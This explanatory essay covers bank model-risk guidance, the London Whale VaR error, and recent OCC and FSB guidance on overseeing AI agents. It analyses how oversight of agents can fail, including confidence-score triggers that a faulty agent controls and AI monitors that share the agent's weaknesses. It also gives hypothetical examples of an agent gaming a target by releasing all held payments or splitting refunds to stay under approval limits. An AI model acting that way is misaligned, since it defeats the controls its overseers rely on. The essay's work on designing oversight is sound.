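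The second part, ongoing monitoring, starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data is still accurate and complete, and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They benchmark the model by comparing its estimates with another model's. They also study overrides, in which employees reverse the model's decision. If the fraud team releases many blocked payments and is usually right, the model needs revision.

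The third is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 payments a 1% chance of fraud, about 100 should be fraudulent. Chance alone would usually produce between 80 and 120. If 160 are fraudulent, the model's estimate is too low. The comparison is harder for blocked payments because the bank often never learns whether they were fraudulent. The bank could release a few at random to find out, but this would let some fraud through.

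### Approving a stream of decisions in advance

Validation requires very little labour per decision. If the fraud model takes 40 person-days to validate and then runs for a year, it makes about 18 million decisions. The validators will have spent about a twentieth of a second on each, compared with two minutes for a person approving payments one by one.

This saving holds only if the model in use is the one that was tested and the cases it receives resemble those in the test. SR 11-7 addressed both conditions by requiring banks to validate material changes before putting them into use, review each model at least once a year, and monitor changes in products, customers and markets.

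These provisions suit a model that stays the same for months. A bank might have updated its lending model every year or two, so the validators' work stayed relevant for most of each version's life. Validation also cannot identify which individual decisions are wrong. A model that passes with a 1% error rate still makes 500 errors a day on 50,000 daily payments, and the bank needs other controls to limit the harm.

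### The London Whale

Nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan's validators approved a faulty model for measuring the risk of a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The bank's Chief Investment Office held the position, and its trader Bruno Iksil became known as the London Whale because his trades were big enough to move the market. People, not software, made the trading decisions, and the model was part of a limit on them.

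Value at risk (VaR) estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan used a 95% version, so daily losses should have exceeded it on about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 its investment office went over its VaR limit four days in a row, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On 30 January the office switched to a new model, and its reported VaR fell by about half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

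The investment office had wanted a new model because it thought the old one overstated its risk. An independent Model Review Group had to approve the replacement. The bank's Management Task Force reported in January 2013 that the group had come under pressure to finish quickly, which may have made it more willing to overlook practical flaws. The group asked for only limited back-testing. It also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, because it assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate.

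SR 11-7 recommended that a bank adjusting a model run the old and new versions side by side and test both against actual outcomes. JPMorgan's two models disagreed by a factor of two about the same portfolio, so at least one was wrong, and the bank could have seen that warning before it had any losses. The new model might have been better, but somebody needed to explain the difference before the bank relied on it.

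The reviewers found that investment office staff calculated VaR on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone", CFO reports. The bank approved the model anyway and never automated the calculation. Staff kept copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, which SR 11-7 had described as "particularly prone to model risk".

### A sum in place of an average

One formula also contained an error that lowered the VaR, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) recounts. The formula was meant to divide the change in certain rates by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum.

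Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110. Dividing the change by the average of the two rates gives the correct figure, 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. Dividing by their sum gives 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The sum is always twice the average, so every change looks half as large as it was. VaR depends on how much rates move, so the affected part of the estimate is about half what it should be.

This error may not explain the whole fall in VaR, because the two models also used different methods and the Task Force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet. JPMorgan found the error only after deciding to abandon the new model. On 10 May 2012 the bank returned to the previous model and restated the investment office's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million, up from the $67 million it had reported in April.

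The new model also loosened the limit without anybody voting to raise it. For a limit set in terms of VaR,

true risk allowed = limit × (true VaR ÷ measured VaR).

If the limit is $100 million and the model reports half the true risk, traders can take $200 million of risk before any alarm. At Goldman and Morgan Stanley, staff had lifted or raised the limits themselves, and an independent reviewer could have looked for a record of the change. When a model understates risk, traders can exceed the limit without anyone changing it, so a second line that approves changes to limits also has to approve changes to the models that measure risk against them.

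Outcomes analysis would have been slower than a side-by-side comparison, but it could probably still have revealed the error. If daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution, losses would exceed a VaR set at half its proper size on about one day in five, instead of one in 20. Over a quarter with 62 trading days, the validator would expect about 13 such losses instead of three. That would be hard to dismiss as bad luck, though by then the traders would have had three months to add to their position.

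### How much the model mattered

The loss exceeded $6.2 billion. *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a Bloomberg news story that the campaign group Better Markets republished under that title, describes the loss as "fueled by" the adoption of a formula that understated risk. The model did remove an obstacle, but the case study adds that the traders and their managers disregarded several other risk measures and limits in the same quarter, and the Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches in the first four months of 2012. People who ignored those warnings might have ignored a correct VaR as well. The eventual loss was about 47 times even the old model's figure of $132 million. It built up over months, so a one-day measure could not have predicted it.

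Weak challenge seems to have been the larger problem. CFO reports that some of the Chief Investment Office's risk managers did not think they were independent enough to question its practices, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the position. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) admitted that the office's judgement, execution and escalation had been poor.

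The Model Review Group was in a better position because it sat outside the investment office, but it still let the office's deadline affect its work. SR 11-7 had warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and a lower VaR benefited an office that was over its limit. A validator outside the office could have kept the limit tied to the old model until the new one ran on proper systems. The traders would have had less room under the limit, with very little downside for the bank.

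Much of this account comes from JPMorgan's own review. Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013) quotes Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, who thought that using outside law firms did not remove the bias as long as employees directed the work. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) says that a board committee, with its own lawyers and expert adviser, carried out an independent review and agreed with the substance of the bank's findings. The Senate subcommittee criticised managers and traders much more harshly, but the accounts agree on the basic facts about the model.

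The board's committee recommended more systematic reports to directors on model approval and significant breaches of limits. It also wanted the directors' risk committee to approve any hiring or firing of the chief risk officer. JPMorgan used at least four VaR models for this portfolio between January 2012 and April 2013. There can be good reasons for such changes, and the bank said the latest one made the measurement consistent with similar products elsewhere. But a director looking at a chart of VaR over those fifteen months could not easily tell whether a movement reflected a change in risk or only a change in method.

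### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, jointly with the OCC and the FDIC. The OCC sent it to national banks as Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but gives banks much more discretion over when and how to apply them.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
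| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to produce estimates | A *complex* quantitative method of this kind; simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such theories do not count |
| Banks concerned | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Timing of reviews | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes, among other things |
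| Use before validation | Possible if data or other limits made validation infeasible, with other controls in place | Possible in circumstances such as "an urgent business need", with suitable controls |
| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | No separate provision; reviewers need the standing to bring about change |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

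There are good arguments for giving banks more discretion. A bank with 1,000 models that spends five days a year reviewing each one needs about 23 full-time reviewers, and many of those models may hardly matter. If the bank stops reviewing the trivial ones every year, it can spend longer on those that could cause serious losses. The Federal Reserve attributes the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The law firm Davis Polk calls the revised guidance "more principles-based" in *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies' revised model risk* (2026).

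A bank below the $30 billion mark may still need the guidance if its models are unusually complex or widespread, or if it does business outside ordinary community banking. Otherwise, the agencies expect smaller banks to rely on their own risk management. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

The exception for urgent business needs is more worrying in light of the London Whale. An office that has exceeded its limit and wants a new model quickly could easily call its need urgent. SR 26-2 calls for limits on use or closer monitoring in such cases. Those safeguards would have helped at JPMorgan if somebody had enforced them, but the office there had a poor record of respecting limits.

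The narrower definition also leaves unclear whether the spreadsheet that runs a model's calculations is part of the model. JPMorgan's VaR model would clearly still qualify as a model, but the mistake in its spreadsheet was simple arithmetic, a division by the wrong number. A bank that counts only the statistical theory as the model could leave that spreadsheet out of validation. It is more sensible to read the definition as covering every calculation that feeds the estimate, however simple.

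Fixed rules also fall outside the definition, including most of the hard limits that stop orders and payments. A rule that blocks refunds above £200 has no underlying theory for a validator to examine. But Citigroup's trading limits show why someone still needs to check that the figure in such a rule is sensible and that the rule works.

### No supervisory criticism for non-compliance

SR 26-2 states that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor model risk management. Supervisors could therefore still act against a bank that suffers large losses through an untested model, but an examiner who finds a skipped validation and no sign of harm has a much weaker case.

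The legal change is smaller than it looks, because under rules the agencies have had since 2021, none of their guidance is binding in itself. In practice, however, banks had treated SR 11-7 as close to a requirement, and it ended with an instruction that all banks make sure their practices conformed to it.

The wording probably matters most inside the bank. A validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could once tell its owner that examiners would object. Now the validator has to argue that the model is dangerous, which takes more evidence and more standing. This may lead to better arguments and fewer empty formalities, but it also removes some support from validators, who already had little influence, according to Risk.net.

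### Where the guidance leaves AI

The revised guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other forms of AI remain in scope, so a bank should validate a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of fraud as it would any other model.

The guidance may therefore cover only part of a process. For example, the bank's AI agent might get a score from the fraud model and then decide whether to release a held payment. The guidance covers the score but not the agent's decision. The validator could approve a good fraud model while the agent releases payments despite high fraud scores.

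SR 11-7 did not explicitly exclude generative AI, but much of it would have fitted the guidance badly, because SR 11-7's definition of a model required a quantitative output and an agent usually produces text or an action. A footnote called for a rigorous control process for more qualitative methods but did not describe one. The 2026 exclusion makes a clearer difference for a language model that produces a number, such as a credit rating, which would arguably have counted as a model under the 2011 definition but is outside the 2026 guidance.

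Banks still have to control the excluded systems, but SR 26-2 leaves them to decide how, using their existing risk management and governance. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and does not itself set standards.

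The UK has taken a broader approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a system that produces text can qualify, and it does not exclude generative AI. The PRA also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for model risk. A British bank that uses a language model to sort complaints therefore has a better starting point for deciding who must validate the model, but it still has to work out how to validate it.

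### Models that retrain themselves

Some models update automatically on new data weekly, daily or after every case. Fully validating each version is rarely practical. If the fraud model retrains weekly and each validation takes 40 person-days, the bank needs nine or ten validators for this model alone. A team of four would take two weeks to validate each version, and the bank would have replaced it twice by then.

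Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 sets out a procedure for models that retrain automatically, but SR 11-7 distinguished recalibration from larger changes. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's numbers to fit new data but keeps its structure, needed only an independent review. A change of structure or technique, or a complete redevelopment, needed validation before use. SR 26-2 ties the timing of validation to the "frequency and scope of model changes". A bank can therefore reasonably approve the retraining process in advance and set conditions under which an update must wait for human review.

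For the fraud model, that approval would cover where the training data comes from, which parts of the model may change and how far. An automatic test then checks every new version before it goes live. The test might require the version to catch at least 85% of the fraud in a set of past payments while blocking no more than 1% of the honest ones. If the new version fails, the bank keeps the previous one.

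The validators should keep those past payments away from the developers and the retraining process, because a model trained on the test cases can pass by memorising the answers. The validators also need to update the test cases, because a model that recognises last year's fraud well may miss this year's.

The validators can also review the payments on which the new version and the last one they validated make different decisions. If the two differ on 3% of payments, that is 1,500 a day. A validator learns far more about the update from reading 100 of these than from reading 100 payments chosen at random, about 97 of which would have had the same result under both versions. Comparing with the last validated version also catches the slow drift that ESMA warns about in trading algorithms.

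Even a good automatic test becomes less reassuring when the bank uses it very often. Suppose that one update in ten is seriously faulty and the test misses 5% of the faulty ones. Any given update then has a 0.5% chance of putting a faulty model into use. Over 52 weekly updates, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.995⁵² ≈ 23%.

With one update a year, it would be 0.5%. The comparison slightly overstates the case against frequent retraining, because a faulty weekly version may last only a week and a model that never updates becomes less accurate. But a bank should be able to show that weekly updates improve the results enough to justify the extra risk. For many models, monthly updates may work almost as well.

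Outcomes analysis is also difficult because the results can arrive long after the model has changed. Victims often report fraud within days or weeks, but a borrower may take a year to default. If a bank retrains its lending model every week, it will have put about 52 newer versions into use by the time it can judge the first one.

There may also be too few results to judge any single version. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default but the true rate is 3%, and each weekly version approves 500 loans. The bank would expect 10 defaults per version and get about 15. If it raises an alarm only when a count that high would occur less than 5% of the time under the predicted rate, it has only about a 43% chance of detecting the error. Combining three weeks of loans raises this to about 80%. The validator is then judging the retraining process, which is what the bank approved,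 but may not be able to tell which version went wrong.

Early signs can help in the meantime, and SR 11-7 recommended them as a supplement to back-testing for models with long forecast horizons. For loans, a validator might look at missed first payments or a sudden rise in the model's approval rate. The second line can also set a hard limit on the approval rate, or on the total lent in a week, to contain the effect of a bad update before anyone understands it.

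Models from outside suppliers are harder to oversee, because the bank may not control when they change and may not see their code or training data. SR 11-7 still expected banks to validate their own use of such products, relying more on sensitivity tests and benchmarks. As a precaution, a bank can send the supplier's model the same few hundred test cases every day and compare the answers with those from the day of validation. If the answers change when nobody at the bank has changed anything, the supplier has probably updated the model. The second line can then limit the model's use until the validators have reviewed it, provided that the contract and the bank's systems allow the bank to go back to the earlier version or do without the model for a while.

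## What bank supervisors now say about AI agents

The model guidance of April 2026 does not cover AI agents. On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, gave examiners of American national banks guidance on them. Almost three weeks earlier, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and standard-setting bodies, had published its final guidance on AI. Neither document is binding on banks, but both bear on who should oversee an agent and how independent that overseer has to be.

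### The OCC's six pillars

"Super Intelligence" is the US government's new name for all AI, under an executive order from the autumn of 2026, and does not imply abilities beyond a human's. The OCC's new framework covers ordinary business uses such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC says the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance still applies to other kinds of model. The agency also discloses that it prepared the document with AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

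The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. The right-hand column shows how each pillar applies to the bank's imaginary agent, which refunds fees, changes customers' details and releases held payments.

| Pillar | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may take | It may release a held payment but not create a new one |
| Risk | The consequences if an action is unsuitable | A released payment may be impossible to recover |
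| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | An employee approves certain releases |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named executive answers for it |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Staff can release payments by hand if the agent stops |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testers run invented harmful actions through a copy |

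Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk their board is willing to accept) for it. This is sensible up to a point, because a mistaken payment is an operational risk whether a clerk or an AI agent sends it, and the independent risk function already has people who deal with operational risk. A separate AI department might know the technology better but would probably know less about payment fraud.

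The drawback is that a bank may have no team that sees its whole exposure. Suppose six departments each run an agent on the same supplier's model. Each department's risk looks tolerable, but one faulty update from the supplier would affect all six on the same day. The OCC says the framework may help identify how AI risk spreads between categories, but it does not ask banks to add up that risk.

### Ranking an agent by what it can do

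The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may rank each use by those consequences, the "transfer of agency" from people to software, and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

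A crude program with access to the payment system could therefore rank near the top, even though it is too simple to count as a model under the April guidance and may not be validated at all.

The law firm Morrison Foerster lists more of the factors a bank might use in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), including reversibility, the agent's permissions, the sensitivity of its data and its connections with other systems. For the imaginary agent, a ranking might come out like this:

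| Task | Actions per day | If one goes wrong | Can the bank undo it? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee refunds | 30,000 | The bank loses a small sum | Usually | Low |
| Changes to customers' details | 19,000 | A customer misses letters or security codes | Yes, once someone notices | Medium |
| Releases of held payments | 1,000 | Money goes to a thief | Often not | High |

If the bank ranks the agent's tasks separately and has people approve only the releases, it needs five reviewers. It would need about 240 if it treated the whole agent as one high-risk use and had people approve everything.

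But a task-by-task ranking can miss dangerous combinations. If an agent changes the phone number on an account and then releases a payment from it, the bank will call the wrong number, and the customer may lose the last chance to object. Companies forbid one employee to both set up and pay a supplier for much the same reason. The bank should rank the two permissions together above either one alone, or give them to two agents with separate logins.

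Ranking a use partly by its human oversight is also somewhat circular. If the bank records that a person approves each release, the use may drop to a lower tier and then receive lighter testing. But human approval can fail to catch an error, as it did when Citigroup's trader approved the $444 billion basket at three successive screens. It would be safer to rank the agent first as though it had no oversight, and to lower the rank only after someone has tested whether the oversight works.

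### Human control and validation

The OCC divides human control into human-in-the-loop approval and human-on-the-loop monitoring, in which the monitor has "authority and practical ability to intervene". According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may base the level of human involvement on the work's potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume.

High volume can be a reason for either more or less control. An agent that takes 50,000 actions a day can repeat a mistake thousands of times in a morning, which is a reason to control it more closely. But approving that many actions is expensive, which gives the business a reason to ask for less approval. Consequences and reversibility are better guides to whether a person should approve an action. Volume is more useful for deciding how much of the remaining work software has to do.

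"Practical ability" is the harder part of the second definition to meet. Citigroup's independent monitoring team probably would not have met it in 2022, since its staff could only email another desk. An examiner could check it by asking the person on duty to halt a test copy of the agent and timing how long that takes.

The framework also treats some principles of model validation as useful for agents. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the consequences of a use, how quickly it changes, and how much it relies on outside or continuously updated models. The bank may also take into account "non-determinism", meaning that an agent may respond differently to the same case at different times.

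Non-determinism makes testing much more laborious. Suppose that an agent mishandles a particular fraud case in one run out of 20. A validator who runs the case once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the validator has to run it 59 times, since

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

For a set of 200 cases, that makes 11,800 runs. A computer can do them overnight, and it can also score them if the only question is whether the money left the account. If a person has to judge whether each reply to a customer was misleading, at two minutes a reply, the scoring takes 393 hours, or 56 working days. The validator could therefore score every run by hand only for the few cases that matter most.

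Letting banks adapt the *independence* of validation is harder to justify. A bank that changes its agent every week needs independent testers more, because every change can introduce a fault, but has less time to wait for them. The framework lets the bank decide how to balance the two, and the team that wants to release the update will usually prefer the faster option. A better compromise is for independent staff to write the tests and hide their contents from the developers, who can still run them through a locked system as often as they like.

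### Independent challenge without an obligation

The OCC puts "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" into a single component under assurance, and puts performance monitoring and accountability under oversight. The three lines model instead assigns challenge to the second line and audit to the third. An examiner who follows the OCC's grouping might look to challenge mainly for evidence that existing controls work, although the second line has most of its influence before an agent starts operating.

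The OCC says that higher-consequence uses of AI agents may warrant "more independent validation", tighter restrictions on autonomy, and more direct human oversight. Morrison Foerster mentions approval authority at important stages of an agent's life. If the bank included independent staff in those approvals, they could object before launch.

However, the framework does not require banks to include them. The OCC says the document sets no supervisory expectations and creates no enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that banks are not expected to assess their own AI or its risk management against it. The framework accordingly uses mild wording: a bank "may" document an agent's purpose, and its controls "could" become more intense.

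There is a case for this restraint. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly, and a detailed rule on agents written in early 2026 might already be making banks spend money on the wrong things. Community banks would also struggle with all sixteen components, and examiners are to adjust their work to a bank's size and complexity. Large banks will probably still study the document closely for signs of what their examiners may ask about.

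The weakness appears when a risk officer and the head of a business disagree. The risk officer may want independent testers to spend a month on a profitable agent, and can point out that the OCC associates greater independence with cases where the consequences are serious. The head of the business can correctly reply that the OCC does not require it.

### What the FSB changed between June and October

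The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft of 10 June, lists twelve practices for financial firms. The FSB called them a menu to help boards and senior managers, and invited comments until 22 July.

The tenth practice concerned human oversight. In *Response to Consultation*, Shankar Siva, a governance and risk adviser who has worked with financial firms in Australia, quotes the draft's call for overseers to have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Incentive matters because someone who is able to stop an agent may have strong reasons not to. For example, a product manager's bonus may depend on how many payments the agent clears.

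The draft also suggested that firms assign monitoring to staff who had not designed or developed the system. These staff could still work in the first line, as under the European rule for trading algorithms. Other suggestions included separate identifiers for agents, limits on their actions, and checks for "rubber-stamping", in which a reviewer approves everything without reading it. A bank could look for this in its own records. If a task needs two minutes and a reviewer typically takes six seconds, the reviewer is probably not checking it properly.

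The final version, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) presents as a framework for stronger AI governance, appeared on 15 October. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) describes these changes on agents:

| Subject | June draft | October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Agents pose distinct challenges for it | More intensive oversight for higher-risk uses |
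| Approval | Several forms of human involvement to choose from | Clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
| How to think of agents | As "synthetic employees" | As systems that "do not reason like humans" |

The FSB attributed the changes to comments on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

The advice about synthetic employees had some practical merit. If a bank treats an agent like a new member of staff, it will give the agent its own login, a narrow set of permissions and a manager who answers for its work. These are good precautions whether or not the bank calls the agent an employee.

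Comparing an agent to an employee misleads when a bank relies on the employee's common sense. Suppose a bank tells a clerk to make sure no payment stays on hold for more than a day. The clerk will understand that suspicious payments are an exception, or will ask. An agent might meet the same target by releasing every held payment at 23 hours, including the suspicious ones. The FSB now warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A risk function therefore needs to review an agent's goals as carefully as its permissions.

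Mistakes also spread differently. If 240 clerks handle the payments, one who misunderstands the policy affects perhaps 200 decisions a day until a colleague notices. An agent that misunderstands it makes the same mistake on every relevant payment, and no colleague is doing the same work correctly.

### Siva's test of independent oversight

Siva thought the draft's practical suggestions were good but lacked a criterion for independence. In the draft's examples, a system might refer a case when its output had a low confidence score, a customer-service system might alert staff when it detected frustration in a conversation, and an agent might request help when its accuracy fell or a user asked for a human. In most of these cases, the human's attention depends on information from the system being overseen. Siva points out that a system that is confidently wrong will not alert its supervisor.

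He proposed that firms ask three things about any form of human oversight:

1. Does the trigger for a person's attention come from somewhere other than the system?
2. Does the person's information come from somewhere other than the system?
3. Can the person interrupt or override the system without relying on it to cooperate?

If any answer is no, the firm should treat the arrangement as part of the system and compensate for the missing independence. The test comes from Siva's working paper, so he has an interest in its adoption, but it fits several accidents that didn't involve AI. JPMorgan's investment office calculated the VaR figure meant to limit its own trading. At Citigroup in 2021, a faulty control would have had to report its own failure.

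Siva also asked firms to distinguish the controls they have approved from evidence that those controls operated for a particular decision. A bank's policy might require an employee to review every large release. To defend one release to a customer who lost money, the bank would need to show who reviewed it, what that employee saw, and that the agent could not have proceeded without them.

### A confidence score as the trigger

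Suppose the bank's agent scores each action from 0% to 100% and refers anything below 80% to an employee. It refers 1,000 actions a day, enough work for five reviewers, and these include three of the day's five harmful actions. A random sample of 1,000 would contain a harmful action once every ten days on average, so using the score sends reviewers about 30 times as many harmful actions as random sampling would.

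Having the agent refer actions to reviewers is much less reliable as a safeguard. Suppose a supplier's update makes the agent overconfident, so its referrals fall from 1,000 a day to 300 and include only one of the day's five harmful actions. The reviewers now miss four a day instead of two, but the manager sees a 70% drop in workload and may well conclude that the agent has improved. JPMorgan had a similar problem with its surveillance, where missing data looked like good behaviour.

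A fraudster can also exploit the confidence score without any update. Convincing forged documents may make the agent both more confident and more likely to be wrong, so review is least likely for the actions that most need it.

The arrangement clearly fails Siva's question about the trigger. Whether it fails on information depends on what the reviewers see. If the agent summarises each case for them, they see only what it has selected, but if their screen takes the account history and the reason for the hold directly from the bank's records, they can judge the case independently. On interruption, a hold works without the agent's compliance if the payment system itself waits for an employee's approval, whereas an instruction telling the agent to wait depends on the agent following it.

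The table compares this with other arrangements for the same agent.

| Arrangement | Independent trigger? | Independent information? | Independent power to interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refers low-confidence cases, with its own summaries, and waits | No | No | No |
| Payment system holds large releases for an employee, who sees the bank's records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee watches a dashboard that the agent fills in, and can revoke its login | No | No | Yes |
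| Separate program compares releases with fraud reports, and staff can revoke the login | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second line can still use confidence scores if it checks them. If the scores are accurate, no more than about 5% of actions that score at least 95% should be wrong. A reviewer who reads 200 of these actions should find at most ten errors on average, so finding 25 is good evidence that the scores are too high. This check works only for common errors, not for harm as rare as one action in 10,000.

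Siva's test also has limits. An arrangement can pass it and still fail, because it does not assess whether the overseer is competent or paying attention. Goldman's Mission Control, for example, had real power over the circuit breakers and misused it. Complete independence is sometimes impossible. A reviewer may need the agent's own record of its steps to understand why it released a payment. That record can help explain the decision, but it should not be the only evidence that the payment was made.

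### AI that monitors AI

According to the June draft, at scale "monitoring may need to be continuous or performed by AI". The bank's hypothetical agent, which takes 50,000 actions a day, already operates at that scale. The OCC's framework also covers observing an agent in real time, including watching for rare events that could cause serious harm. At this volume, software would have to do most of that monitoring.

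Siva includes monitoring by AI among his examples of inadequate independence, describing the monitor as another AI system "standing in for" the one under oversight. The concern is strongest when both run on the same underlying model. Suppose that a monitor normally catches 90% of harmful actions and therefore misses one every two days. Now suppose that half of the harmful actions result from a weakness the two systems share, and that the monitor catches only 20% of those. Its overall catch rate is

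0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%.

It misses more than two harmful actions a day, or about 820 a year instead of about 180. The bank may not discover this from its tests, particularly if it used the same model to write the test cases.

Siva points out that this can also become a problem for the whole financial system. The FSB had already warned that firms relying on the same models could behave alike. If they also rely on those models' confidence scores and alerts, a fault in a popular model would harm many banks' decisions and, at the same time, weaken their ability to notice the fault.

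AI monitors can still be useful. A monitor that runs on another supplier's model, reads the payments ledger instead of the agent's summaries, and sends its alerts to someone who can revoke the agent's login meets the three conditions fairly well. But different models may share weaknesses, since their developers often train them on similar material, so the bank also needs hard limits that do not depend on any model's judgement and people who occasionally check actions that no monitor has flagged.

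### How far the final guidance answers him

The new approval triggers partly meet Siva's first condition. A risk-based trigger might require approval for a payment above £10,000 or to an account the customer added that week. Both tests use facts about the payment that the agent's confidence does not affect.

However, Reuters describes the trigger as a point at which the agent must *seek* approval, and a bank could implement this in two ways. It could instruct the agent to ask before releasing more than £10,000. The agent then has to recognise the case and stop by itself, so the control depends on the system it is meant to restrain. Or the bank could set the payment system to hold every such release until an employee approves it. Only the second method passes Siva's test, but a policy document could describe either as "human approval above £10,000".

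The payment system also needs to apply the trigger to totals. If refunds above £100 require approval, an agent told to resolve complaints quickly may find that it can issue two refunds of £75 without approval. The result is the same as when a manager splits a purchase to stay within a spending limit, even if the agent has no dishonest purpose.

Reuters mentions no change to the overseer's information or power to interrupt, and does not report whether the guidance kept the draft's remark about monitoring by AI. The call for more intensive human oversight does not necessarily contradict that remark, because people can oversee an agent by supervising a program that monitors its actions. According to Reuters' account, the guidance has moved closer to Siva's position on the trigger but has not adopted his general test.

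In its July response, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, broadly agreed with the FSB's draft on AI's benefits and risks, and welcomed its recognition that *not* adopting AI can also create risks (GFMA, 2026). It asked the FSB to keep its approach proportionate, technology-neutral and principles-based, and opposed turning the practices or case studies into prescriptive requirements.

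The minimum standard Siva wanted for every firm conflicts less with the other response than it seems to, because his three questions do not require any particular technology or number of staff. A small bank could satisfy them with a limit in its payment system, a report from its ledger and an employee who can disable a login. His questions are arguably closer to a principle than the FSB's own trigger for approval, which a bank can satisfy on paper without making the approval independent.

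### Independence from the system and from the business

Siva's test concerns independence from the software, whereas the three lines model concerns independence from the people who profit from it. A bank can have one without the other. A product manager who has direct access to the payments ledger and can disable the agent passes Siva's test, even if disabling it would cost the manager a bonus. A chief risk officer who relies on the agent's own daily report does not have this conflict of interest, but may not learn of a problem until it is public.

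The American documents do not settle who should have access to the ledger and control the switch. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that banks were "relying on existing risk-management frameworks" for AI (Quartz, 2026). At large national banks, these frameworks follow the OCC's older guidelines, under which independent risk management designs the limits.

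These guidelines therefore give the second line stronger grounds for a say over agents than the new framework does. But they predate AI agents, and a bank that follows them still has to decide whether its risk staff will see the agent's actions in the ledger or only in the business's reports, and whether they can disable the agent outside working hours without the business's approval.

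## Coding agents and the limits of approving each action

The guidance for banks treats human approval as a safeguard for an agent's riskier actions. Programmers have already tried approving actions on a much larger scale with coding agents, which write software and run commands on the programmer's computer to build and test it. These commands can also delete files, install programs or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex at first asked users for permission frequently. During 2026, both companies introduced software that grants most of those permissions in the user's place.

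### The original arrangement

By default, Claude Code asked before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user could approve, refuse, or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind. Codex could do more without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex could read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands inside a "sandbox", a restricted area whose limits the computer enforces. It needed approval for anything outside the sandbox, including many ordinary network requests.

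This was human-in-the-loop approval under favourable conditions. The programmer had set the task, usually knew the project and would probably have to repair any damage. A reviewer who approves payments all day knows much less about each one. But the programmer also wanted to finish the work, and every approval prompt delayed it.

### What users did with the prompts

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts when Anthropic wrote that article. By August 2026 they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic does not describe the sample behind either percentage.

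Most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. A plan sets out an approach to the work, so users have more to object to, including matters of taste. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did some of their oversight at this early stage, by setting limits and planning with the agent.

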